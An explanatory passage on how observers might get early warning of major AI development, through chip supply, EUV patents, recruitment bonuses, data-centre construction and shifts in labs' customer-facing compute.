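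For AI, the earliest warning would come from the supply of chips. A country that cannot buy enough advanced chips abroad has to make them, which requires lithography machines, memory factories and people who know how to run them. Reuters found that Chinese recruiters had offered chip specialists signing bonuses of about $420,000 to $700,000, and that a former ASML manager's team had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Anyone could have read the patents before the prototype EUV machine became public. They were evidence that China was working seriously on the technology, but not that a machine was running.

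Construction and large orders of electrical equipment come next, usually a year or more before a data centre opens. Chip deliveries give less notice, perhaps months, and a sudden shortage of computing power for ordinary customers might give only weeks before a large training run finishes. These later signs are more specific, because a company that takes chips away from paying customers loses income and must have a reason, but that reason could be training an ordinary public model.

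Input traces give little warning when a developer finds a better training method that runs on chips it already has. Observers would then have to learn of the method from someone who worked on it, or wait until the developer used the result. They can prepare by keeping current estimates of each known laboratory's computing power and how much of it serves customers. If the amount serving customers suddenly fell sharply and no new public model followed within a few months, observers would have reason to ask how the laboratory was using the rest.
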